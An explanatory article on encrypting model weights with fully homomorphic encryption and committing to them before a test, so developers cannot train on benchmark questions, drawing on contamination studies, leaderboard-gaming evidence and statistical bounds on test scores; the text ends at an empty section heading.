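# Fully homomorphic encryption of model weights as a safeguard against training on the test set

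## Why would anyone lock a model before showing it the test?

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets one party compute on data it cannot read. Under one proposal for AI testing, the developer would give the evaluator an encrypted copy of the model before the test questions appear, and the evaluator would run the test on that copy. The procedure is elaborate, but without some safeguard a developer could train the model on the test questions and raise the score that others use to judge it.

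A current AI model consists of code and a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run the model on many examples, measure how far each output is from the desired one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. To find out how well the trained model will handle new cases, someone holds back a test set of questions with known answers, which are used to score the model but not to train it. A test set shared by a whole field is called a benchmark.

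A model's score on a 1,000-question test set is an estimate of how well it will answer the far larger number of similar questions that users will ask later. Like an opinion poll, the test uses a small sample to represent a much larger group, and it can fail in the same way. If a campaign knows in advance which 1,000 people the pollster will call, it can send canvassers to those people and win the poll without gaining support among other voters.

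The extreme case is a lookup table. If a benchmark publishes 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, a programmer can write a short program that stores every question with its answer and picks an option at random for any other question. The program would score 100% on the benchmark and about 25% on new questions of the same kind, despite having no knowledge of the subject. A neural network can hold such a table in its weights, mixed in with real skill, and a reader cannot distinguish the two from the score alone.

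Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed how to get nearly the same behaviour from an ordinary trained model. Their running example is an insurer that wants to deny claims but must first pass an accuracy audit. The insurer takes the audit cases with their correct answers, adds close copies of each case with the answer "deny", and trains a decision tree (a model that sorts cases by a chain of simple questions) on all of them. The tree gets every audit case right but denies any other claim that isn't almost identical to one. In their experiments, one attack of this type produced a model with over 99% accuracy on the audit set and under 30% on new cases from the same source. Each step of the training followed the rules, so a proof of correct training would not have caught the attack.

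### How test questions get into a model

Models are often trained on test data by accident. Developers train language models on text from the web, which includes benchmarks and the forum threads and code repositories that discuss them. The presence of test data in training data, accidental or not, is usually called contamination. Evaluators cause some of it. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of benchmarking papers. In 42% of those papers, researchers may have passed test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 by running their tests through a service whose terms did not rule out learning from conversations. The survey put the total at 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks.

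A developer can also train on the test on purpose, as the insurer does. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) use "benchleaking" for real test items entering the training data, and "benchmaxxing" for writing similar items, or tuning to a benchmark's answer format, without using the real ones. Benchmaxxing is a grey area. It puts no real test items in the training data for anyone to find, but it too can raise a score by more than it improves the ability being tested.

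A developer can fit a model to a test without seeing the questions, by tuning it repeatedly against the reported scores. The developer submits a model, receives a score, changes something and submits again, keeping whatever raised the score. Each score reveals a little about the test, and after enough rounds the model fits it. *CapBencher*, which proposes benchmarks with a built-in alarm for such fitting, points out that keeping the questions private does not prevent this. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite a leading laboratory that tried 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the top scorer.

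### How much it matters in practice

The most direct evidence comes from a November 2026 study by Qin and colleagues. They tested four public base models, which had finished their main training on text but had not yet been tuned to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and a question from a benchmark's test set, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Any base model will write more questions in the same format, but ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, produced the next real test questions, in order, with the correct answers. In one programming problem it even reproduced a typo from the original, "examble". The researchers counted an item as leaked only if it was absent from the prompt and the output matched the complete question, all its options and the reference answer. They then recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every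 leaked item marked wrong. In the table below, HumanEval consists of programming problems and OpenBookQA of multiple-choice science questions.

| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | OpenBookQA items leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0.0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0.0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
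| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

With this adjustment, ERNIE drops from first place to last. That is harsh, because ERNIE would presumably have solved some of the leaked items anyway, so the leak raised its score by less than 16.6 points. However, the probe misses any item that a model learned in training but does not reproduce. The output also doesn't show whether the test files got into the training data through carelessness or intent.

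Qin and colleagues also found traces in later stages of training. They repeated an earlier probe of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks graded by hidden checks. On 9 of 63 tasks, the model's output included grading rules that appeared neither in its instructions nor in anything it had read while working. Its predecessor's output did so on 1 of 63. An automatic judge counted these cases. One task requires a harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges, but when the researchers had the model list its instructions, the list included all four ranges that the hidden checks use. Vocal ranges are textbook knowledge, so the model could have guessed them, but the increase from one task to nine is harder to explain by guessing.

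If a model can recite test questions, it has seen the test, but this doesn't show how much of its score depends on having seen it. Singh (2026) measured that effect in *LeakScale* by deliberately leaking information to models. The experiment used 2,048 families of small database and Python tasks, each with four options, where only an invented private fact determined the right one. Singh trained matched pairs of adapters (small sets of extra weights) for two models. In each pair, one adapter saw the facts for half of the tasks and the other saw the facts for the other half, so every task could be compared on the same model with and without exposure. Without exposure, accuracy was about 25%, the level expected by chance. Exposure raised it by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of task.

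How much a leaked test set raises a model's score depends heavily on how many copies the model trains on. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million weights. They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, into the web text used for training. With up to about 10 copies, the models did hardly better than clean ones, which had seen none, but near 100 copies their scores jumped to the ceiling. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to the level of the clean models, which was practically zero. These models are tiny by current standards, and the thresholds may well differ for large ones.

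In Singh's experiment, by contrast, the gain survived rewording almost intact, probably because the two studies leaked different things. Singh's reworded tasks still depend on the same private fact, whereas a small model that has memorised a long solution word for word can no longer reproduce it once the wording changes. Rewriting old questions will therefore expose only some contamination.

Cheating takes a developer little effort. In an experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model with 7 billion weights averaged 42.47% on six benchmarks after further training on 15,000 clean examples. With 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the six benchmarks, it averaged 53.27%. With 1.2 million clean examples, it averaged 61.18%. Training on a few thousand test items therefore gave more than half of the improvement that came from eighty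 times as much clean data.

Developers have acknowledged the problem. In February 2026 OpenAI announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that it was abandoning a programming benchmark it had released in 2024. For some tasks, every leading model it tested could reproduce either the human-written fix used as the answer key or exact details of the problem text. Trask and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues had already found strong signs of leakage in roughly half of the 31 models they examined in 2024.

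### Why not check afterwards, or keep the test secret?

An alternative to locking a model is to look for contamination after training. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a good idea of how well this works. The study used two models with 8 billion weights each, identical except that the makers of one had inserted test items into its training data between 1 and 256 times. The researchers tested whether several standard detectors could distinguish inserted items from clean ones by the probabilities that the model assigned to their words. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.52 to 0.56 for items inserted once, and 0.98 or better for items inserted 64 or 256 times.

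Leakage too faint for a check to detect may still matter. Schaeffer and colleagues found flat scores at low doses, which gives some support for ignoring it, but they also found that larger models gain more from each copy, and their largest model had only 344 million weights. The case for ignoring faint leakage also assumes an honest developer. Luck and colleagues proved that an attacker can add enough copies of the audit cases to the forged training data that a standard statistical comparison of the two sets flags nothing.

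When a test must stay secret, neither the evaluator nor the developer wants to hand over what it holds. If the evaluator sends the questions to the developer's servers in readable form, only trust and contracts keep them out of the next round of training. If the developer sends the weights instead, it hands over a model that took an enormous investment to build and may have dangerous capabilities. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark.

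### The cryptographic tools

Cryptography has several tools for parties in this position. Ordinary encryption turns readable data (plaintext) into ciphertext, which looks like noise to anyone without the secret key.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one weight in a model of many gigabytes produces a completely different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) uses a hash of the weights to let customers check that the model they are using is the one whose score was published.

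A commitment is a value that someone publishes now to fix a secret they may reveal later, like a sealed envelope. It must be binding, so that the sender cannot later reveal different content, and hiding, so that nobody can learn the content from the published value. A hash of the file alone is binding but not fully hiding, because anyone who suspects a particular file can hash it and compare. Adding a random number to the input before hashing prevents this.

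A zero-knowledge proof convinces a second party that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, it could show that the model behind a given commitment answers at least 950 of the 1,000 test questions correctly. The evaluator can then verify the score without seeing the model's weights.

*CryptoCredit* (2020) defines fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) as encryption that allows arbitrary computations on encrypted data without decrypting it. The owner encrypts a message *m*, somebody else applies a function *f* to the ciphertext, and the owner decrypts the result to get *f(m)*. The message can be a customer's medical record or a model. *Security for Distributed Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposed encrypting a trained network's weights so that others could run the network on their own machines without being able to read the weights. *FHE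 for Open Model Audits* (2024), a blog post, suggests that the evaluator encrypt the test set instead.

The developer finishes the model, encrypts its weights with FHE and hands them over before the evaluator produces the test questions. The evaluator then runs the encrypted model on the questions, and the key holder decrypts the result. Fixing the model before the questions exist stops the developer from retraining on them, though a plain commitment to the weights would also do that. Encryption keeps the weights secret while they are on someone else's computer, and is justified only when the evaluator has to run the model without reading it.

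## How does the protocol work, step by step?

In the simplest form of the protocol, the developer keeps the only decryption key and the evaluator's questions are unencrypted. The sequence below combines pieces that several authors proposed separately.

1. The developer finishes the model. Only the developer holds the weights at this point. If it has already got hold of the test questions, it can train on them now, and no later step will undo that. It can also enter a different model from the one it sells: a stronger one to impress customers, or a weaker one to seem harmless.
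2. The developer generates the keys. It keeps a secret key, which decrypts, and prepares an evaluation key, which lets other people compute on ciphertexts but not read them. The encryption settings must suit the model, so they reveal a little about it. In one version of *HE-MAN* (2023), a tool for running neural networks under FHE, the settings include the maximum number of multiplications in the model.
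3. The developer encrypts the weights. The evaluator cannot tell from the ciphertext whether it contains the finished model, an untrained one or random numbers.
4. The developer delivers the ciphertext, the evaluation key and the code that runs the model. It also publishes a hash of the ciphertext somewhere that nobody can backdate, such as a newspaper or a blockchain (a public ledger that no single party can rewrite). The developer still has its readable copy, but further training of that copy no longer affects the test. It could cheat by delivering ten models and later acknowledging only the best, so the rules should allow one entry per test.
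5. The evaluator draws or writes the test questions. It could cheat by tipping off a favoured developer before step 4, or by choosing questions that it expects a particular developer's model to fail.
6. The evaluator runs the test. It feeds the readable questions through the encrypted model, and the answers come out encrypted. It then compares them with the answer key, still under encryption, and adds up the matches to get one encrypted number. A dishonest evaluator could skip questions, or send the developer an encrypted weight in place of the score and ask for it to be decrypted. A third party with the same files can catch this by repeating the computation.
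7. The developer decrypts the number and announces the score. Since nobody else can read the number, the developer could turn 812 correct answers into 912 unless it has to prove that it decrypted honestly.

The evaluator learns only the total because individual answers would give away part of the model. A buyer or evaluator with enough questions and answers can train a copy, which is known as model extraction. *Gimme That Model!* (Amorós, Hafiz and colleagues), a report on selling trained models, recommends limiting the number of questions or charging for each one. It also warns that a network's structure may itself be valuable intellectual property. Encrypting the weights does not hide that structure, since the evaluator needs the code to run the model. A developer could in principle also encrypt a description of the whole computation, but Amorós and colleagues doubt that this is practical.

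Putting step 4 before step 5 protects against retraining. Luck and colleagues describe a certification procedure with the opposite order, in which the company, an insurer in their example, sees the audit data before it commits to a model. The commitment stops the insurer from switching models after the audit, but the insurer could still fit its model to the audit cases before committing to it.

### What must be fixed besides the weights?

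A model's answers depend on its weights and on the software and data around it. If the developer can change that software or data after seeing the test, it can raise the score without retraining.

| Component | What it does | What a developer could do after seeing the test |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code | Runs the weights on a question | Add a rule that recognises test questions and returns stored answers |
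| Tokenizer | Converts text into the numbered pieces that the model reads | Reword awkward questions on their way to the model |
| Prompt | Gives instructions and examples before each question | Include the answers among the examples |
| Decoding settings | Determine how the software picks each word, and how long an answer may be | Try many settings and keep the best |
| Random seed | Starts the sequence of random choices | Try many seeds and keep the best |
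| Retrieval index | Stores documents for the model to look up | Add documents that contain the answers |
| Tools | Let the model use other programs, such as a web search | Pass the questions to a stronger model |

Choosing the seed after seeing the scores can raise the reported score by a couple of percentage points. Suppose a model's results on 600 of 1,000 questions are the same for every seed, while its results on the other 400 vary with the seed like independent coin tosses. Its score then has a standard deviation of 10 questions across seeds. The best of 20 seeds will beat the average by about 19 questions, or almost 2 percentage points.

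The evaluator runs the model, so the developer can make late changes only by sending them to the evaluator, perhaps as a "bug fix". The two sides can prevent this by putting every component in one archive and publishing its hash with that of the encrypted weights. If the prompt is secret, the developer can encrypt it with the same key as the weights. The evaluator's scoring code also needs a published hash, because a small change in which answer formats count as correct can change a score.

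Trask and colleagues worked out a procedure for agreeing on the code, though it uses a secure enclave (a protected area of a chip) instead of FHE. The model's owner submits inference code, the evaluator submits evaluation code, and both must approve all the code before any of it runs. Each side can first upload a mock version of its model or test so that the other can write compatible software without seeing the real one. Either side can black out secret parts of its code, and an automatic check confirms that those parts call only approved functions that can't send data out. The two sides also decide in advance whether one or both will receive the result.

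Even with every component fixed, converting a model to run under FHE can change its answers. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes a check. Before encrypting anything, the researchers recorded each run's configuration and the model's output for each example. They accepted an encrypted run only if it reproduced the recorded output. An outside evaluator has no readable outputs to compare with, but the developer could supply its model's answers to a few practice questions at step 4. If the encrypted model's answers matched these after decryption, the conversion probably worked.

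Retrieval and tools cause a more basic difficulty. When an encrypted model requests a web page, the request is a ciphertext that the search engine cannot read. On a benchmark like Terminal-Bench, where models type commands into a computer, the computer could not execute the encrypted commands. Either the tool must also run under FHE, or the key holder must decrypt messages throughout the test, which reveals much more than a score. The protocol therefore suits self-contained questions much better than tests of AI agents.

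### Why the evaluator may have to commit to the test

The protocol so far lets the evaluator choose the questions after receiving the model. The evaluator can't read the weights, but it may know the weak points of the developer's earlier models. If it can request several decryptions, it could also run several tests and publish only the lowest score.

*Trustless Machine Learning Contracts* (Kurtulmus and Daniel, 2018) addresses a similar problem in a contest run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. An organiser offers a reward for a model that performs well on its data, and other people submit models. A dishonest organiser could test the models on fake data, declare that they had all failed and keep them without paying.

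To prevent this, the organiser divides its data into groups of about five examples, adds a random number to each group and publishes a hash of each group. The program then selects the training and test groups using the hashes of recent blockchain blocks, which are hard to control. The organiser reveals the training groups immediately and the test groups only after submissions close. Anyone can check the revealed data against the published hashes.

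The organiser still has some influence, because it can time its request for the random draw and has up to five blocks to choose from. Kurtulmus and Daniel calculate its chance of getting the exact split that it wants. With *G* groups, *k* of them for testing, and *L* chances to draw, the probability is roughly

*P* = *L* / (number of ways to choose *k* groups from *G*).

With 10 groups, two of them for testing, there are 45 possible splits, so an organiser has about an 11% chance of getting one particular split in five draws. With 20 groups, four of them for testing, there are 4,845 splits and the chance falls to about 0.1%. But an organiser is unlikely to insist on one exact split. If it would accept any of the most favourable 1% of splits, it would have about a 5% chance of getting one in five draws, however many groups there were.

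*Golden Grain* (2020), a design for a model marketplace, has the organiser commit to its test data on a blockchain before announcing the task, so it can't swap the data later. However, the test data must then exist while developers are still training, and someone may leak it.

The evaluator can avoid this by generating the questions afterwards from shared randomness. The developer and the evaluator each pick a random number and publish a commitment to it. Once the encrypted weights arrive, both reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the two differ and 0 where they agree, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is random as long as at least one party chose at random, and because of the commitments, neither can pick a number in response to the other's. A program then uses the result as a seed to generate questions or select them from a large bank.

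The party that reveals second can see the outcome first and may refuse to continue if it dislikes the result. Kurtulmus and Daniel faced a similar problem with organisers who never reveal the test data. Their program then scores the models on the training data, which they call "far from ideal", but the submitters at least get paid. That remedy would be useless here, because a score on training data is weak evidence of how a model performs on new cases. A rule that whoever backs out forfeits the test would work better.

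### Encrypting the weights, the test or both

FHE can protect the model, the questions or both, and only some of these arrangements deal with retraining.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who can decrypt | Does it stop retraining on the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights encrypted, test readable | Evaluator | Developer | Yes, if the weights arrive before the test exists |
| Test encrypted, weights readable | Developer | Evaluator | No, it only hides the questions |
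| Both encrypted, key held jointly | Anyone | Developer and evaluator together | Yes, if the weights arrive before the test exists |

When the weights are encrypted and the test is readable, the evaluator runs the test on its own computers and never has to show the developer the questions. It can publish them afterwards or keep them for another model. However, the developer decrypts the result, which could leak information about the test. Amorós and colleagues point out that FHE results can carry traces of the other party's secret input unless whoever computes them takes precautions, such as adding extra noise.

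The usual way to use FHE with neural networks would be to encrypt the test and let the developer run its own readable model on it. *Crypto-Nets* (Xie, Bilenko et al., 2014) gives the example of a hospital that wants a cloud service to predict whether a patient will be readmitted, but may not reveal the patient's file. The hospital encrypts the file, the service runs its model on the ciphertext, and only the hospital can read the prediction. In a test, the evaluator takes the hospital's place and the developer takes the service's. The developer can't train on questions it can't read, but it can still change its model and tune it to the reported scores.

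Amorós and colleagues based their sales protocol on this arrangement. The buyer encrypts test data and sends them to the seller, who runs the model and returns encrypted answers. If the buyer likes the decrypted answers, it pays for the model and receives it, then runs the same data through it and checks that the answers match. Since the seller has never seen the data, it would struggle to substitute a cheaper model that gives identical answers. A match is therefore evidence that the buyer received the model it tested, but the check requires a readable copy of the model, which an evaluator doesn't get.

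This protection depends on keeping one key secret. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that encrypted test sets are vulnerable if the private key leaks. The danger is greatest when the evaluator has published the encrypted questions, because it can't recall the copies. A developer that obtained the key could decrypt the test and train its model on it, since this arrangement doesn't fix the model beforehand.

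When both sides encrypt, they need a key that neither controls. *The Landscape of Multi-Party Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Wong, 2025) describes a family of methods that combine FHE with secure multi-party computation, so that several parties can compute on their encrypted data without a trusted third party. In the version that suits a test, the developer and evaluator create a common public key and each keep one share of the secret key. The developer encrypts the weights and the evaluator encrypts the questions, both with the public key, and anyone can run the computation. Decrypting anything requires both shares, so the evaluator can't read the weights, the developer can't read the questions, and neither can misreport the score unnoticed.

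*FHE for Open Model Audits* outlines such a scheme but calls it "not practicable". It would need a new key for each model, a fresh encryption of the test set each time and a separate scoring program for each dataset. Managing a key among several parties is hard in other uses of FHE too, and *Open, Application-Driven FHE for Ethereum* lists it, along with speed, among the obstacles to adoption. Computing on two ciphertexts is also slower than combining a ciphertext with a readable number. *Fully Homomorphically Encrypted Deep Learning as a Service* (2021) estimates that encrypting a network's weights as well as its data makes it about ten times slower. Leaving the questions readable would avoid little of this slowdown, because everything the network computes after its first layer is encrypted anyway.

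A jointly held key is useful even if the test is readable, because it prevents the developer from decrypting the score alone and lying about it. Encrypting the questions as well helps the evaluator most when someone else's computers run the test. Google DeepMind (2026) used a secure enclave instead of FHE to hide a model from the test's owner and the test from the model's owner.

### Where the idea came from

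The idea of running an AI system under FHE is older than its application to testing. Craig Gentry constructed the first FHE scheme in 2009. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a forum post written soon afterwards, proposed containing a dangerous AI by running it under FHE, so that its output would stay encrypted.

The earliest known proposal to test encrypted models on questions that appear later is a December 2016 comment on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a major topic. The commenter, probably the writer Gwern Branwen, had just attended a workshop on AI safety and blockchain at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. The institute lists Branwen among the participants.

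The comment was about arms races, in which two countries that misjudge each other's AI may take dangerous risks. Neither wants to hand over its best system to prove how good it is, so each would give the other a homomorphically encrypted copy. Both countries would run both systems on the same encrypted test and learn only which did better. A program would generate the questions at test time from a seed to which each country had contributed a random number, so that neither could fit its system to the test. The comment does not specify who would hold the decryption key, although comparing two encrypted results requires a common key or some equivalent.

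A country could also enter a poor system on purpose. The author replied that a country that did this would learn little from losing, so both countries had an incentive to enter their best systems. That is a weak safeguard, since a country may care more about misleading its rival than about learning from the result.

Another commenter objected that homomorphically encrypted software was so slow that an AI might be obsolete before its test finished. The author answered that governments would accept a 10- or even 100-fold increase in computing cost for national security. For small models, speed is no longer a serious obstacle. Kun (2026), in *updates on heir homomorphic encryption*, ran a fraud detector on an encrypted transaction with 82 features in about 2 seconds, using a single processor thread. However, that network is tiny compared with a language model, and Kun encrypted the transaction,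 not the weights. For language models, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) says that homomorphic encryption would let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights, but that the technology is "far from being ready".

In February 2018, Kurtulmus and Daniel were more explicit about the order of events. Their contest closes submissions before the organiser reveals the test set, which they say is to prevent overfitting. Anyone can read the submitted weights on the blockchain, and Kurtulmus and Daniel suggested homomorphic encryption as a possible remedy. Combining this encryption with their submission deadline gives the protocol described here, but they left encryption out of their own version and warned that it would make the contest more expensive to run.

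Amorós and colleagues described a similar arrangement in 2019, at a Microsoft training camp. After presenting their protocol for selling models, they considered a buyer who wants to try out a dataset before paying for it. The buyer encrypts its model and sends it to the data's owner, who runs it on the unencrypted data and returns an encrypted result. The encrypted-weights test divides the work in the same way, but here the buyer wants to learn about the data, so the order of events doesn't matter.

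Other designs fix the model first without FHE. IBM applied for a patent on one in April 2020, and Dayama, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Confidential Machine Learning Models*, set out the granted version. In the patent's main claim, a customer's request for a model comes with test data, which might suggest that the developer sees them at the start. The description explains that the data may stay hidden until submissions close. The order is clearest in the claim about competitions:

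- The platform commits to the training and test data and reveals only the training data.
- The competitors train their models and commit to the weights.
- The platform reveals the test data.
- Each competitor reports its score with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model achieved it.

The competitors run their own models, so nobody else needs the weights, even encrypted. *pvCNN* (2022) uses the same combination for image-recognition networks. The developer commits to the network in advance, the testers commit to their inputs, and the developer can then prove results on "unexpected test inputs".

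*FHE for Open Model Audits* returned to homomorphic encryption in October 2024, but its basic scheme encrypts the test set instead of the weights. The evaluator would supply the encrypted questions and run the evaluation in public, on a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face. A regulator would own the data, approve the test and issue certificates. The scheme doesn't require developers to freeze their models before the test appears.

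## What does fixing the model first guarantee, and what does it leave open?

If the evaluator draws the test questions after the developer has fixed the model, the developer cannot have adjusted the model to those particular questions. The score on a large enough test is then very likely to be close to the model's accuracy on all questions of the same kind. This holds for any model, even if its developer wants to cheat.

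Call the share of all such questions that the model gets wrong its true error, and the share of the *n* test questions that it gets wrong its measured error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the probability that the two differ by more than *d*:

*P*(|measured error − true error| > *d*) ≤ 2·exp(−2*nd*²)

With 10,000 questions and a gap of 2 percentage points (*d* = 0.02), 2*nd*² is 8 and the limit is 2·exp(−8), or about 0.0007, so at most about one test in 1,500 would be that far off. With 1,000 questions and a gap of 5 points, the limit is 2·exp(−5), or about one test in 74. Halving the gap at the same probability takes four times as many questions.

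The formula doesn't depend on the model's size or training method, but it does require that the questions be drawn independently from one source after the model is fixed. Each question is then like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with a probability equal to the model's true error rate. Over many tosses, the share of "wrong" results is rarely far from that probability.

Every model has some lucky tests, on which its measured error is far below its true error. They are rare, so a random draw seldom produces one. But different models have different lucky tests, and a developer who has already seen the test can look for a model that is lucky on it. Such a model always exists, because a lookup table that stores every question with its answer has a measured error of zero and a true error of about 75%, however long the test is.

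Making the test longer is not a practical way to guarantee an accurate score for a model made after the test. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) sets out that if a developer fixes *k* models before a test of *n* questions, the probability that any of their scores is off by more than *d* is at most 2*k*·exp(−2*nd*²). For a model made after the test, *k* would have to count every model the developer could have made. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. To keep the error below 5 points for all of them, the test would need more than 2 trillion questions. The score of a model made after the test may still be accurate, for instance if the developer ignored the questions, but the length of the test no longer guarantees it.

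Statisticians know the same problem from ordinary data analysis. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes analysts who pick the variables that seem to predict an outcome and then run a standard significance test on the same data. The result looks far stronger than it is because the test doesn't account for how the variables were picked. Medical researchers guard against this by registering their analysis plan before they see the data, and a developer who commits to a model before testing it does much the same.

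### Commit, sample, prove

Luck and colleagues turned this order of events into a certification protocol in July 2026. It prevents attacks like the one in their insurance example, which depend on seeing the audit cases before committing. The protocol has three steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its model.
2. The auditor draws *n* fresh questions and sends them to the developer with the answers.
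3. The developer gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model passes an agreed check on those questions.

A proof system is sound if a cheater cannot get a false statement accepted. In earlier certification schemes, the statement concerned only the audit set. The auditor wants to know about all questions like those in the audit set, but no finite sample can separate a true error of 5.0% from one of 5.1%. Luck and colleagues therefore defined a relaxed form of soundness, which adds a slightly looser requirement alongside the real one. A protocol is sound in this sense if the auditor almost always rejects a model that fails even the looser requirement, whatever the developer tries.

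The main theorem reduces the design of such a protocol to a statistical problem. Suppose a model that meets the real requirement fails the check on a random audit set with probability at most *p*, and a model that fails the looser requirement passes with probability at most *q*. If the commitment and zero-knowledge proof are secure, the whole protocol rejects a good model with probability at most *p* and accepts a bad one with probability about *q*. The developer can't switch models after committing, and the auditor learns nothing about the model except that it passed.

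Two models may share the same commitment, although nobody can feasibly find such a pair, so the published value alone doesn't determine the model. To handle this in their proof, Luck and colleagues imagine extracting the model from a successful cheat and replaying the audit with new questions. If they get the same model each time, the statistical limit applies to it. Otherwise, the developer has broken the commitment, which is supposed to be infeasible.

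For an accuracy audit, the real requirement is a true error of at most *t*. The auditor passes any model with a measured error of at most *t* + *δ*, and the looser requirement is a true error of at most *t* + 2*δ*. Luck and colleagues suggest 10,000 questions with *δ* = 0.02. If *t* is 5%, the auditor passes models with a measured error of up to 7%, with these results:

| True error of the model | Result of the audit |
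|---|---|
| 5% or less | Passes, except with a probability of at most 0.0007 |
| Between 5% and 9% | May pass or fail |
| More than 9% | Fails, except with a probability of at most 0.0007 |

The uncertain zone between 5% and 9% is wide, since a model with 9% errors makes almost twice as many mistakes as one with 5%. The zone would run from 5% to 7% with 40,000 questions, and from 5% to almost 18% with 1,000. These figures are cautious because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, an error rate near 50%. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a sharper formula for questions marked right or wrong, which narrows the margin by up to half when the error rate is far below 50%.

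### Many models and one published score

A developer could commit to 27 models, have them all tested and publish only the best score. Each model was fixed before the test, but the developer chose which one to publish by its result. On a test of 1,000 questions, the probability that a given score is off by more than 5 points is at most 0.013. The probability that at least one of 27 scores is off by that much could be 27 times as high, or about 0.36.

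To bring the probability back to 0.013, a reader has to allow a wider margin:

*d* = √( ln(2 × 27 / 0.0135) / (2 × 1,000) ) ≈ 0.064

With 27 committed models, the margin rises from 5 points to about 6.4. It grows slowly with the number of models, reaching only 7.7 points with 1,000. Choosing among committed models therefore does much less harm than training on the test set, provided that readers know how many models there were. If the developer hides the 26 models it didn't choose, readers will apply a margin that is too small.

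The typical gain is smaller than the margin. If all 27 models had a true accuracy of 70% and made mistakes independently, the best would score about 73% on average. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so the actual gain would be even smaller.

The number 27 is the count of private variants on Chatbot Arena mentioned earlier. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) traced them to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They counted 43 variants when they included the Arena's separate ranking for image tasks. The Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, so the margins for a test of 1,000 questions don't apply to it directly, but choosing the best of many noisy scores has the same effect there.

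Singh and colleagues entered the same model in the ranking twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had an uncertainty of roughly 20 points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A developer that is allowed to keep the better of two such scores gains four places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

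It is less clear how much private testing adds to a score. Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputes the larger figure and says that the numbers in the original plot had nothing to do with the real Arena. LMArena also pointed out that it publishes a score only for the model that the developer releases, but the developer can still see all the private scores before choosing which variant to release. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by LMArena's reply and wrote that it skipped over the paper's point.

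Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. Commitments would make these rules easier to enforce, because each entry leaves a dated public record. The evaluator can list every commitment with its score, or with a note that the developer withdrew. But a developer could get around even a limit of one entry per test by entering through subsidiaries or friendly companies.

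The number of attempts still needs a limit even if each attempt uses new questions. In the accuracy audit above, a model with more than 9% errors passes with a probability of at most 0.0007. If the developer could submit such a model 1,000 times, with a fresh audit set each time, the model's chance of passing at least once could be almost one in two.

### Questions that leak or that a developer can predict

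Suppose a developer has obtained a share *q* of the test before committing and stored the answers in its model. If the model's true accuracy is *a*, its expected score is *q* + (1 − *q*)*a*. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 60% would score about 68% if it had stored the answers to a fifth of the questions. The dated commitment would then give the score false credibility.

A model may score well without a leak if the new questions resemble old ones it was trained on. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* cites a check of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4 solved all ten of the older problems and none of ten recent ones. With samples this small, a difference in difficulty could explain part of the gap, but memorised solutions are the more obvious explanation. An evaluator who received the weights first and then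 reused the older problems would still have tested the model on familiar material.

A random draw doesn't help if the developer has a copy of the whole question bank. If the bank has 5,000 questions, for example, the developer can store all the answers and be ready for any selection. The evaluator therefore needs either a bank that has stayed secret or new questions that nobody could have written down before the commitment. To get new questions, it can have people write them afterwards, base them on later events, or generate them from a random seed that both sides contributed to.

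If a program generates arithmetic problems by inserting new numbers into fixed sentences, a developer who knows the program can train the model on millions of similar problems. Hoeffding's inequality still applies, because the developer could not know which numbers would come up. The score therefore accurately estimates how well the model solves problems from that program, but the model may be much worse at arithmetic problems phrased differently.

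### Can an evaluator reuse a hidden test?

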